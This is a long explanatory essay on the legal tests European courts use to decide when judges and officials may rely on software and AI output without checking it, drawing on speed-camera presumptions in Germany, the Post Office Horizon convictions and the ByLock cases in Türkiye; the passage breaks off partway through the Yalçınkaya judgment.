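# When Courts and Public Authorities May Rely Automatically on AI Output: The Competing Legal Tests

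## The question and the law behind it

A benefits office uses a computer system to check claims for signs of fraud. The system flags one claimant, and the office stops her housing payment without anyone there opening her file first. She challenges the decision in court, and the court upholds it because the system had flagged her claim.

The claimant is imaginary, but the first half of her story resembles real cases. In 2006 Indiana launched a plan to automate eligibility checks for several welfare programmes, including food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) reports that the system's rules treated almost any slip in the application process, even a missed telephone call from a caseworker, as an active refusal to cooperate, which meant a denial of benefits. It adds that caseworkers could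 not easily correct such mistakes.

Courts and public authorities now act on many kinds of software output, from scores and matches to whole drafts. They rely on an output automatically when they treat it as settling a point without independently checking whether it is right in the case at hand. Often that is sensible. Judges do not re-add a spreadsheet's columns by hand, and an office that repeated all of a system's work would gain nothing from using it. In other cases, automatic reliance is plainly a failure to do the job. European courts have used several inconsistent tests to distinguish the two.

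### Three separate complaints

The claimant's lawyer could argue that the office had no right to use the system, perhaps because no statute authorises it. She could also argue that the official should not have acted on this flag without checking it, or that the flag was wrong because her client committed no fraud.

People often treat these complaints as one, but one can be justified when another is not. Parliament may have authorised the system in detail, and the official may still have been wrong to stop a payment solely because the system flagged it. If the claimant did commit fraud, an official who never checked was right only by luck. An official who checks conscientiously will still sometimes get the answer wrong.

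Idaho, for example, used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults. Smuha reports that an entry for "other neurological impairment(s)" cut one type of budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with feeding cut it by $5,715. Both should have raised it, as a human assessor would have known, because further impairments call for more money. So the resulting budgets were wrong. Whether Idaho could lawfully use a formula to set budgets is a separate question, and so is whether an official who received one of these figures could properly pass it on without examining it.

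European law has no general answer to the last kind of question, whether a particular official or judge could act on a particular output without checking it. It falls between legislation on AI, which mostly governs which systems an authority may use and how their makers must build them, and the correctness of the output, which is a matter of evidence in each case. The question arises twice in the benefits case. The official took the flag as proof of fraud, and the court then took the same flag as proof that the official had decided properly, so both decisions rested on one computation.

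Officials behave like this for ordinary reasons. According to Smuha, they have targets for handling files quickly, they know too little about the system to dispute its results, and they defer to mathematics that looks objective. All three reasons apply even where the system only makes a recommendation and a person signs the decision.

### What a legal test contains

Lawyers call a rule for deciding such a question a test. A complete test specifies what the court examines, the threshold to be met, who must prove what, and the consequence of failure.

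One example is the test for the reasons that national courts give for their judgments. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, summarises it. The test applies to the written judgment, which must reply specifically and explicitly to the arguments that were decisive for the outcome, but need not answer every argument in detail. The person complaining has to point to a decisive argument that the judge left unanswered. If she succeeds, the result is a finding that her trial was unfair. Suppose the benefits claimant had argued that the system confused her with another woman of the same name. A judgment that only repeated that the system flagged her would fail this test. The same judgment might pass if she had instead complained about computers in general.

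Changing one part can reverse the result on identical facts. Suppose the office has never measured the error rate of its flags and the manufacturer keeps the program secret. The office loses if it must prove that the flags are reliable, but the claimant loses if she must prove that they are unreliable. The threshold matters as much, because a rule that some person must look at the flag is easy to satisfy, while it is harder to show that the person had the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The consequences also vary, since a court may send the decision back, exclude the output as evidence, award damages, or do nothing because the outcome would have been the same.

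Two courts can also apply the same test and disagree because they differ in the intensity of review, which is how closely they examine the decision. Suppose the system matches two names to one address, and the office concludes that the claimant lives with a partner and reduces her benefit. A court reviewing lightly asks only whether any reasonable official could have reached that conclusion. It upholds the decision because two names at one address is some evidence of a partner. A court reviewing more closely asks whether the office got its facts right and considered what mattered. It overturns the decision if the official ignored a tenancy agreement in the file showing that the man was a lodger. A court that decides the matter afresh hears the claimant and the man and determines for itself whether they live as partners.

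A court that reviews decisions only lightly may therefore let automatic reliance stand without approving of it. A court with what the European Court of Human Rights calls full jurisdiction, meaning power over all the relevant questions of fact and law, can make up for the office's failure to check the match, provided that the court does not also accept it unchecked.

### Two courts, two catalogues of rights

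Two European systems of rights supply most of the tests. The older one is the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. People who believe a state has violated their Convention rights can apply to the Convention's court in Strasbourg, but only after they have tried the remedies that the national courts offer. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), British prosecutors had used data that the French authorities extracted from EncroChat, an encrypted communications service. The two defendants complained to the Court about France, but it rejected their applications because they had not first gone to the French courts. The Court decides whether the state breached the Convention, but it is not a further court of appeal and cannot quash the national decision.

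The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the European Union's catalogue of rights. It binds the Union's institutions, and member states when they implement Union law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on its meaning. The benefits claimant could not normally take her case there. Instead, a national judge who is unsure what Union law requires sends the Court of Justice a question and uses the answer to decide the case. Luxembourg's rulings therefore tend to explain what legislation requires in general, while Strasbourg's concern what one state did to one applicant. The United Kingdom has left the Union and remains under Strasbourg only.

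An asylum ruling by the Court of Justice in Luxembourg is relevant to automatic reliance on AI output, although the case involved no AI. The applicant had sought protection from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict. The authority refused based on a single number, the ratio of casualties to population in the area, without comprehensively examining the applicant's circumstances. As Smuha recounts, the Court cautioned that this approach threatened to reduce the protection that individuals may need. Its reasoning would be much the same if a machine had calculated the ratio.

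Four provisions recur in the cases. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal in criminal cases and in disputes over civil rights and obligations. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to the collection and storage of personal data. Article 41 of the Charter gives people a right to good administration, which includes being heard before an adverse measure is taken, seeing their file and receiving reasons for the decision. Its text addresses the Union's own institutions, but the Court of Justice holds national authorities to similar duties, as general principles, when they apply Union law. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before a court.

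It is still partly unclear what Article 6 requires when a case involves AI. A Council of Europe handbook on human rights and AI suggests that a party should know what role the system played, the criteria on which it operates and how it might affect the outcome. It adds that the defence in a criminal case probably needs to be able to challenge the system's scientific validity, biases and errors, and that trade secrets may hinder this. Courts do not have to follow this guidance. The handbook also cites the European Court of Human Rights' settled position that no single unvarying rule can define a fair trial, which is one reason a general test for relying on AI has been slow to appear.

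### The steps of rights review

When a state limits a right that it may restrict for good reason, such as the right to private life, judges first ask whether the measure has a legal basis that people can find and understand. They then ask whether it pursues a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, a test that states seldom fail. Next, they ask whether the measure is necessary, meaning that it answers a real need and that nothing less intrusive would have worked. They also assess proportionality by weighing the burden on the individual against the benefit to the public. Throughout, they look for safeguards against arbitrariness, meaning rules and checks that stop officials from using a power however they like. The Charter prescribes much the same sequence and adds that no limit may destroy the essence of a right.

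In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), France lost at the weighing stage. The case concerned ordinary software, an online platform that lawyers had to use to file cases in the French courts of appeal. The Strasbourg court applied a version of these steps to the right of access to a court, which is part of Article 6. It accepted that electronic filing served a legitimate aim, since digital tools can improve the administration of justice. But the platform's form had no entry for this lawyer's application, a request to set aside an arbitration award. To file electronically, he would have had to describe it in inaccurate legal terms, so he filed on paper. The Court of Appeal accepted the paper filing, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled that he had to use the platform. The Strasbourg court held that this formalism placed a disproportionate burden on the applicant and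 breached Article 6.

The Dutch childcare-allowance affair shows disproportion on a larger scale. Smuha describes how the tax authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had acted in good faith but could not document part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. An official who applied that rule correctly would still have produced an unjust result, and the authority's use of an algorithmic system made matters worse.

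The European Court of Human Rights has come closest to judging an AI system in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which it decided on the question of safeguards. Police used facial recognition to track down a man who had held a peaceful solo demonstration, and arrested him on the underground. The Court said that such technology requires detailed rules on its scope and application and strong protection against abuse, especially when the police use it live. It found a violation of Article 8. The Court based its judgment on Russia's use of the technology and did not have to decide how far an officer may trust a match.

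That is typical of this form of review, which is suited to deciding whether a state may run a system. It affects the individual official mostly when judges treat a human check as one of the safeguards that make the whole scheme acceptable. The duty to give reasons applies more directly to the official or judge who receives the output. In *X v. Latvia* (2013), a child-abduction case that did not involve technology, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Latvian courts had not examined all the relevant points in detail before ordering the child's return. It required reasoning that was "not automatic and stereotyped, but sufficiently detailed". A judgment that cites a system's flag as its only reason would have trouble meeting that standard.

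### Legislation in force and on the way

Three newer instruments supplement these rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main law on personal data, already applies in full. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The AI Act, the Union's regulation on AI systems, sorts them by risk, bans some uses and places duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a reason for it that fits the benefits case closely: because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a result, it may be hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit suffered an unfair disadvantage. Yet the rules meant to help her are not in force. The timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, runs as follows:

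| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the 2026 amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include certain decisions on access to public services |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

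An amending act of 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex lists as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the last two dates, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The delay affects claimants as well as manufacturers, because until December 2027 someone who objects to an official's blind trust in a high-risk system has to build her case from the GDPR, the Charter, the Convention and national law.

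The third instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has not entered into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union deposited on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Union is not a member state, so all three of the required member-state ratifications are still missing.

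### How little Strasbourg has decided on AI

The Court's registry wrote its November 2024 background paper for a seminar of judges, and the paper does not bind the Court. The registry acknowledges in it that the Court has not yet had the chance to address "a significant number of cases" on the impact of AI. Much of the case law in the paper instead concerns newspaper archives, reader comments, hyperlinks and other internet issues. Besides *Glukhin*, the closest cases involve a web form, a Turkish conviction based on messaging-app data, and a search program in an Icelandic fraud investigation. None of them addresses when a judge or official may treat the output of an AI system as correct. The registry suggests using the established principles as a starting point for considering whether and how they apply to AI.

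The Icelandic case, *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), suggests how that might work. Prosecutors investigating a collapsed bank had gathered a vast amount of data and used a program called Clearwell to search it for relevant documents. The accused, former senior figures at the bank, could neither see the full collection nor run their own searches. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that prosecutors may sift material on this scale, but said that giving the defence a say in the criteria for relevance was an important safeguard. It also thought that refusing further searches of documents already tagged raised an issue in principle. It still found no violation on this point. According to the Council of Europe handbook, this was because the prosecutors did not know what the full collection contained either, and the accused had never formally asked a court for access to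 it. The principle extends fairly easily to AI tools, but it covers only part of the problem. The bankers complained about what the search might have left out, so the Court did not have to decide whether anyone could take the program's selection as correct.

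## Courts that presume a machine is right, from German speed cameras to the Post Office

Since 1993, German judges in speeding cases have been allowed to treat a camera's reading as correct, without calling an expert, until the driver gives specific grounds for doubt. This presumption of reliability makes automatic reliance very easy, because the judge doesn't have to do anything until someone else finds a problem.

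English criminal courts presume much the same of computers in general, and that presumption helped the Post Office convict hundreds of innocent people. The cameras and the Post Office's accounting system ran on ordinary software, but a judge deciding whether to trust an AI system would face the same difficulty, because neither she nor the accused can see how the machine reached its result.

### From a reading to a fine

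The rule comes from the Bundesgerichtshof (1993), or Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases. It held that a judge may base a speeding conviction on a full and credible confession, or simply on the measuring method and the speed that remains after a deduction for error. The Bundesgerichtshof (1997) followed the same rule in a case about laser guns.

The methods that qualify are called "standardised measurement procedures". The research service of the German parliament gives the 1997 definition in *Einzelaspekte zum Recht auf Herausgabe von Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020): common standards fix the conditions and steps of the procedure so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. In practice it works like this:

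1. The national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), tests each type of device before the police may use it. It runs the device for several hundred hours at different speeds, temperatures and humidity levels, and checks the software. For one laser scanner, the TraffiStar S350, the tests included 21,121 measurements at two reference sites.
2. A trained officer uses a calibrated device as the manual and the approval prescribe. This covers the checks before the measuring session as well as the session itself.
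3. The authority deducts a tolerance from the reading, in the driver's favour, to cover the errors that no such device can avoid.
4. The court accepts the result unless there are concrete signs of error. Its judgment need only state the method, the tolerance and the speed after the deduction.

A driver who only says that the camera was wrong, or guesses that someone tampered with it, has not given a concrete sign of error. The president of the Saarland appeal court has listed signs that might count: a speed that does not fit the photograph, several vehicles in the beam at once, a breach of the manual, or a driver who checked the speedometer straight after the flash and has a witness.

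In a case before North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2025), a Leivtec XV3 speed camera had recorded a car at 55 km/h on 28 March 2019 where the limit was 30. The authority deducted 3 km/h, the usual tolerance for readings up to 100 km/h, and imposed an €80 fine for driving 22 km/h over the limit. Under the scale then in force, deducting another 2 km/h would have put the driver in a band with a lower fine.

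The driver admitted he was at the wheel but contested the speed, and the local court appointed an expert. The expert could not confirm the reading of 55 km/h within the permitted margin of error because he did not have the raw data behind it. The court convicted the driver anyway. It refused his request for the data on the grounds that the device did not save any and that his lawyer could not explain what he wanted to do with them.

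The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) has approved the procedure for two reasons. Local courts handle so many speeding cases that they could not examine the technology afresh each time, and a speeding fine is an administrative reminder of a duty, less serious than a criminal punishment. The second reason limits the rule, since it would not support the same presumption in cases where people could be sent to prison.

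Agencies benefit from the presumption too. When the police cannot identify a speeding driver, the authority may order the vehicle's owner to keep a log of who drives it. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court held that a standardised measurement limits what the authority must investigate before making such an order and what a court must investigate afterwards, as Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Straßenverkehrsrecht* (2023) reports. An official and a judge may therefore rely on the same reading on the same terms here, possibly without anyone ever examining it.

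### Drivers who cannot look for the error

Drivers have a serious complaint about having to show concrete signs of error, because the best place to look for them may be the raw data, roughly the sensor values from which the software calculates the speed. Without those values, a driver cannot meet the court's condition for investigating further. German courts treat data that the authority withholds very differently from data that the device never saved.

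On 12 November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court (2 BvR 1616/18) left the presumption in place but held that a fair trial requires equality of arms, so a driver may also see relevant information that the authority holds outside the case file. The driver must say specifically what he wants, and the information must relate to the alleged offence in subject and time and have a recognisable relevance to the defence. The authority or the local court decides case by case whether a request meets these conditions. The driver does not have to show an error before he asks, so at least where data exist, he can use them to look for one.

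How much of the measurement evidence drivers can get varies in practice. According to the Oberlandesgericht Bremen, the appeal court there, a local court in Bremen ordered an authority to hand over the operating manual, the officer's training certificate, the file on the measurement with its key, and the device's statistics file if there was one. The local court thought the driver did not need the raw data or the readings of other cars from the same session. In a case described by the Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg, that state's constitutional court, the driver's expert got the file, password and token only after the local court intervened, and then found that he could not check the reading against raw data.

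PTB scientists dispute the relevance of much of this material. In *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung*, which they revised after the 2020 ruling, they argue that neither the statistics file nor the whole series of readings can help to check an individual reading. If courts accept that, drivers will be entitled to less of the material, because their right covers only relevant information.

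### When the device saves nothing

Saarland's constitutional court had already ruled on a harder case on 5 July 2019 (Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, 2019). The driver had received a €100 fine for driving 27 km/h over the limit in a built-up area. The TraffiStar S350 speed camera did not keep its raw data, and the driver's own expert reported that the speed could not be independently checked, even approximately.

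The court heard three experts. PTB's representative said that raw data would not help, because only a reference site can establish whether a device measures correctly. PTB also explained that the device can make more than 100 speed measurements of a vehicle and shows a result only if they are consistent with each other. The other two experts, a consulting engineer and a professor of measurement technology, replied that tests before approval cannot cover every situation on the road. They said an expert could use data from several measurements to model how the device behaves and spot irregularities in a particular reading, without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm. PTB's representative did not contradict this.

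The Saarland court accepted that PTB tests carefully and that errors are extremely rare. But it objected that if the judge need not examine the technical basis of a reading and the driver cannot, no court scrutinises the facts behind the conviction. Inspecting the device later shows only that it works on that day. The court compared the reading with a blood test, another standardised procedure, and observed that nobody would let a laboratory destroy the sample straight after the analysis. It also relied on a ruling on voting computers, in which the Federal Constitutional Court insisted that citizens be able to check the result even though PTB had tested the computers.

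It concluded that a court may not convict on a device's reading if the device saves no raw data and the driver objects, even without giving reasons. Saarland at first took such devices out of service, according to a motion in the federal parliament by the FDP-Fraktion (2021), the liberal parliamentary group.

Hardly any court outside Saarland adopted these requirements. The appeal court in Cologne called them excessive and did not accept that drivers in mass traffic cases can demand a check at any time and without cause, according to another decision of the North Rhine-Westphalian court (2025).

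In June 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear two complaints by drivers who wanted the Saarland rule applied nationwide. The first driver's fine also rested on a Leivtec XV3. The court reasoned that he was asking for more than the 2020 ruling had given him, because that ruling covered information the authority already has, and here the authority did not have the raw data either. He had not shown why the right to a fair trial should oblige the state to keep or create evidence for him. The court also considered it obviously uncertain that such data would help the defence at all.

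These rulings concerned admissibility, so the court did not decide whether convicting drivers on unsaved data is always fair. A driver might still succeed by showing that the state arbitrarily impaired his defence by keeping less data. The federal prosecutor defended the existing system more directly in the parallel case, decided a day later (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023). He argued that Parliament chose thorough testing before use over checks afterwards, partly to keep the courts' workload manageable.

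The driver in that case had a good reply. She said the sensor necessarily produces the data, so she was asking the state to stop destroying evidence rather than to create it. She added that if there is no penalty for failing to save the data, other manufacturers may stop saving it too, which would make the 2020 right of access worthless. The court's answer to the first driver, that the authority has no data either, does not really address this argument. Although both sides lack the data, only the authority benefits from the presumption, and the authority chose the device.

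On 11 March 2025, the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia dismissed several complaints as inadmissible, including the one about the €80 fine, without ruling on the point. The drivers with small fines had not argued in the appeal court that withholding the data violated their right to be heard. In a 2025 case over a €160 fine and a one-month driving ban, the driver had not shown that he formally objected at trial to the use of the reading. He also wanted the constitutional court to ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg about fair trial and unsaved data, but the constitutional court declined because his complaint failed anyway. Saarland's courts therefore still treat unsaved data in the opposite way to nearly all other German courts.

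Some evidence suggests the drivers' worry was reasonable. The driver in the first 2023 case told the court that tests after his conviction had found measuring errors in the PTB-approved Leivtec XV3. Finding them had taken great effort, and the experts thought raw data would have revealed them earlier. The manufacturer asked authorities to stop using the device in 2021. Type approval can therefore miss a fault that individual drivers have no realistic way of discovering, although this does not show that his own reading, or that of the man fined €80, was wrong.

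### The English presumption and Horizon

England once had the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could not use a computer record as evidence unless they showed that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal. It thought the requirement was burdensome and of little use, partly because most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

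That left an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant produces some evidence of a malfunction, the prosecution has to prove that the machine worked. This resembles the fourth step of the German procedure, but the English presumption applies to computers of every kind and doesn't require anything like the first three steps beforehand.

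Horizon was an accounting system that the Post Office began to install in its branches in 1999. The company that became Fujitsu Services built and ran it. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed agents, had to make their cash and stock match the figures in Horizon. When the system showed more money than there was in the branch, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded repayment. In many cases it also brought its own prosecution against the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. Often the Horizon figure was the only evidence that any money was missing.

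A subpostmaster could displace the presumption only with evidence that Horizon had malfunctioned. She could see her own branch's reports, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and a log of known errors. At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, the defence repeatedly asked for more data and for information about faults elsewhere, but did not get all of it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Years later, when more than 500 subpostmasters sued in *Bates v Post Office*, the Post Office still resisted handing over the error log.

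The judge in *Bates* found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall as proof of a real loss that the accused had to explain. The other three appeals failed because those convictions did not depend on Horizon's reliability.

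Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Fewer than 100 had cleared their names on appeal by January 2024. In May 2024 Parliament therefore quashed all remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met criteria such as the date and type of offence, and the Scottish Parliament passed a similar law. Ministers accepted the risk of clearing some guilty people because individual appeals would have taken too long.

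The presumption made the Post Office's failure to disclose far more damaging. Under section 69, the prosecutor at least had to say something about the computer's condition. After the repeal, a prosecutor who kept quiet about known faults could win because the defence knew of none. Defenders of the presumption can say that the Post Office broke existing disclosure duties, and that the rule would have worked if an honest prosecutor had applied it. This is partly right, because if the defence in 2010 had received the error log, it would have had the kind of evidence that puts the burden back on the prosecution.

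The government has been slow to change the presumption. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed to the Ministry of Justice that a party relying on software should first disclose its known faults and the records of how its makers manage errors and changes. The ministry did not ask for evidence on reform until January 2025. It suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, and focusing on software that generates evidence in more complicated ways. The consultation closed in April 2025, and by the end of that year Parliament had not changed the presumption.

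### Why the presumption did more harm in England

The right to rebut the presumption was weak in both countries. A German driver whose camera saves no raw data is hardly better placed to rebut it than a subpostmaster was. The countries differed mainly in what happened before anyone presumed the machine was right.

PTB has no stake in whether a particular driver pays a fine, and it tests cameras at sites where it knows the true speed. The Post Office was Horizon's user, the alleged victim and the prosecutor, and it had commercial reasons to believe in the system. No independent body had certified that Horizon's balances were accurate enough to prove a theft.

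A speed camera measures one physical quantity, usually with a small error, and the authority deducts a margin for that error from the reading. A Horizon balance depended on thousands of transactions passing through a network, and a bug could make it wrong by any amount, so a similar small deduction from each shortfall would not have solved the problem. Cameras are also fairly stable, because the approval covers a particular design and its software, whereas Horizon changed over the years and staff could alter the accounts of a single branch.

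The stakes also differed greatly. A mistaken speeding fine costs the driver some money and occasionally comes with a driving ban, which the Saarland court rightly pointed out can threaten a job. Subpostmasters lost their savings, businesses and liberty. A low error rate that may justify skipping the check for an €80 fine is much harder to accept when the penalty is prison. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the Strasbourg court also allows presumptions against an accused person only within reasonable limits.

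Speed cameras and Horizon also differ in how their faults come to light. One driver rarely learns anything about a camera from another driver's case, whereas faults in Horizon showed up as a pattern, with people in many branches reporting shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office, which was also the prosecutor, collected these concrete signs of error. Any presumption of reliability therefore needs a rule requiring whoever runs the system to report such patterns to courts and defendants. Neither the German nor the English presumption contains such a rule.

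### Could a machine-learning system qualify?

A machine-learning system learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, but that alone does not disqualify it from the German presumption. German courts do not require a judge to understand a speed camera's algorithm, which the manufacturer may keep secret, and they do not require the camera to be perfect. Whether the presumption should cover a machine-learning system depends on whether the system can meet the conditions that make the presumption tolerable.

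Prior certification is possible where the tester can independently establish the right answer. A laboratory can test face matching with photographs of people whose identity it knows, much as PTB tests cameras with cars whose speed it knows. Benefit fraud detection is far harder to test, because the confirmed cases are those that investigators found, and they may have looked mostly at cases an earlier system had flagged. For judgments about whether an asylum seeker is credible, the tester has no known answers to compare against. Who does the testing also matters. Under the AI Act, most makers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will assess their own products, which is closer to the Post Office's position than to PTB's.

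A known error margin is useful when a system estimates a quantity. If software estimates age from a photograph and is seldom wrong by more than four years, an official could allow for four years in the person's favour. But many systems put people into categories, and when one labels an honest claimant a fraudster, the error has no size that the official could allow for. A tester can report how often such flags are mistaken, but the official cannot deduct that rate from an individual flag. She could act only on the highest scores, which should reduce the number of mistakes, but each one would be as serious as before. The error rate would also have to hold for people like the claimant, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group.

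An authority has some control over how stable its model is. It can freeze and certify one version, as long as it tests again after every update. Systems that keep learning, or that a supplier changes remotely, would not qualify. Even a frozen model can become less accurate when conditions change, for instance when new benefit rules alter what an honest claim looks like. The Saarland experts had a similar worry about the camera, citing new vehicle technology and unfamiliar road layouts, but the physics of a laser pulse stays the same. Language models that produce different text each time someone asks the same question would probably not even meet the definition of a standardised procedure.

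Access to data is the condition that AI systems could meet most easily, and they might meet it better than cameras do. Nobody can measure a passing car again once it has gone, but an authority can save exactly what it fed into a model, along with the version and the output, and let the claimant's expert run it again with one detail changed. If the flag disappears when the expert enters a different postcode, the claimant has a concrete sign that something may be wrong. The expert needs permission to use the system but, as with the TraffiStar, may not need the secret code. The German dispute suggests that storage should be a condition of the presumption from the start, since otherwise a supplier can defeat the right of access by saving nothing.

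If a court applied the presumption to the benefits claimant without any of these conditions, her statement that she committed no fraud would count as a general denial, and she would lose. If the office first had to prove independent testing, a tolerable error rate for claims like hers, an unchanged version and complete records, she would at least have evidence to examine. The office would have to prove this with test results, because experience with section 69 suggests that a statement from someone who merely uses the computer is worth little. A narrow system for matching faces or reading number plates might meet these conditions, but a general fraud score probably would not, and an official who received one would have to examine the claim herself.

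## Convictions based on ByLock data in Türkiye

Turkish courts have convicted thousands of people of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation mainly because data linked them to ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The courts presumed both that the data was accurate and that anyone who used the app was a member of the organisation and shared its aims. A German judge who relies on a speed camera presumes only that the reading is accurate.

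The leading case is *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, which a 17-judge Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on 26 September 2023. The Court had to consider what a fair trial requires when the decisive evidence is a large body of data that the defence cannot examine, though the case did not involve AI.

### From a server to a list of names

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. In July 2016 members of the Turkish armed forces attempted a coup, in which more than 250 people died. The authorities blamed the movement around Fetullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, and called it a terrorist organisation, the FETÖ/PDY. They dismissed Yalçınkaya within weeks, and the police arrested him that September.

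ByLock had been on Google's app store from early 2014 until early 2016. Turkish intelligence gained access to its server in Lithuania and found 215,092 registrations, but ByLock did not ask its users for personal details. The authorities therefore identified people through their internet connections:

1. The intelligence service used the server's logs to find the nine internet addresses through which ByLock operated.
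2. The authorities searched the traffic records of Turkish internet providers for connections to any of the nine.
3. They matched those connections to telephone and broadband subscribers.
4. They checked the resulting list against further records from the providers.

By March 2017 the list had 129,862 lines, and Yalçınkaya was on line 114,060. In December the authorities removed 11,480 people, about one for every eleven lines on the March list, because a trap app called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") had connected their phones to the ByLock server without their knowledge.

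In 2019 the Court of Cassation, Türkiye's highest criminal court, quashed a conviction because of the risk of this kind of false positive. Investigators had connection records but no ByLock user ID for the defendant, so a trap app might have caused the connections. Investigators did find a user ID for Yalçınkaya, and an expert counted 380 connections from his phone line on six dates. He denied ever using the app.

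### From the list to a conviction

Under Turkish law, membership of an armed organisation requires much more than using an app, and a record of connections to the app's server does not establish any of the required elements. The courts must find an "organic link" to the organisation, judged by the continuity, diversity and intensity of the person's activities. They must also find that the person knew the organisation's purpose and intended to further it.

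The courts filled the gap with the intelligence service's finding, in an 88-page report, that only members of the organisation used ByLock. The service had some evidence for this. According to the report, almost all the decrypted messages concerned the organisation. The police later identified 53 of the first 100 users, including Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers.

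But this evidence showed only that many members used ByLock, not that every user was a member. The first users of an app may differ from those who join later. Anyone could download ByLock for about two years, and download sites recorded between 500,000 and 1 million downloads.

The Court of Cassation adopted the finding in 2017, in a case against two judges. The judges had also released 63 suspects on what the court found to be a coded instruction from Gülen, so ByLock was not the only evidence against them. The court held that using ByLock proved a connection with the organisation if the person had joined the network on the organisation's instructions and used it to communicate secretly. In Yalçınkaya's case, no court examined whether anyone had instructed him to join. The Turkish government told the Strasbourg court that using the app was enough by itself.

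The trial court convicted Yalçınkaya after a single hearing in March 2017 and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. One of the police reports it relied on was a one-page table of his name, phone details and a date, with no explanation of where the information came from. The court also cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association. These were all apparently lawful at the time, and the government accepted that they could not have proved membership on their own.

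The appeal court inferred from the teacher's education and job that he must have known the organisation's ultimate purpose, but it could have inferred the same about almost any other teacher on the list.

### What the defence asked to see

Yalçınkaya asked for the server logs and for an independent expert to check whether anyone had altered them. He wanted to know whom he had supposedly contacted and what they had written. He also pointed out that the intelligence service had issued three lists of users, that the names on them differed, and that the authorities had pursued only about 115,000 of the roughly 600,000 people who had downloaded the app.

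The trial court refused to extend the investigation. The appeal court appointed a digital forensics expert, but he examined only the reports and records already in the file. The court turned down a request for a panel of three experts. It also asked the police for the content of Yalçınkaya's messages, then gave judgment without waiting for a reply. In October 2018 the Court of Cassation upheld the conviction without responding to his requests for the data. It said waiting for the police report would not have changed the outcome.

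The police completed the report in October 2020. It listed six contacts and one message sent from his account, which read "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya". The account had received one message, a greeting from someone else. The report also included emails forwarded to his account and others, which mostly praised the Gülen movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government. The judges had convicted him without seeing the emails, which a prosecutor could have used, or the greetings, which the defence could have used.

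### A presumption of guilt

The European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that Türkiye had violated Article 7 of the Convention, which prohibits punishment without law. The Court accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial app and that using it might suggest some connection with the Gülen movement. But it found that the Turkish courts had not explained how using ByLock proved that Yalçınkaya knew of violent aims, intended to further them or belonged to the organisation's hierarchy. The Court of Cassation had described seven layers of followers and accepted that people in the two outermost layers might not know those aims.

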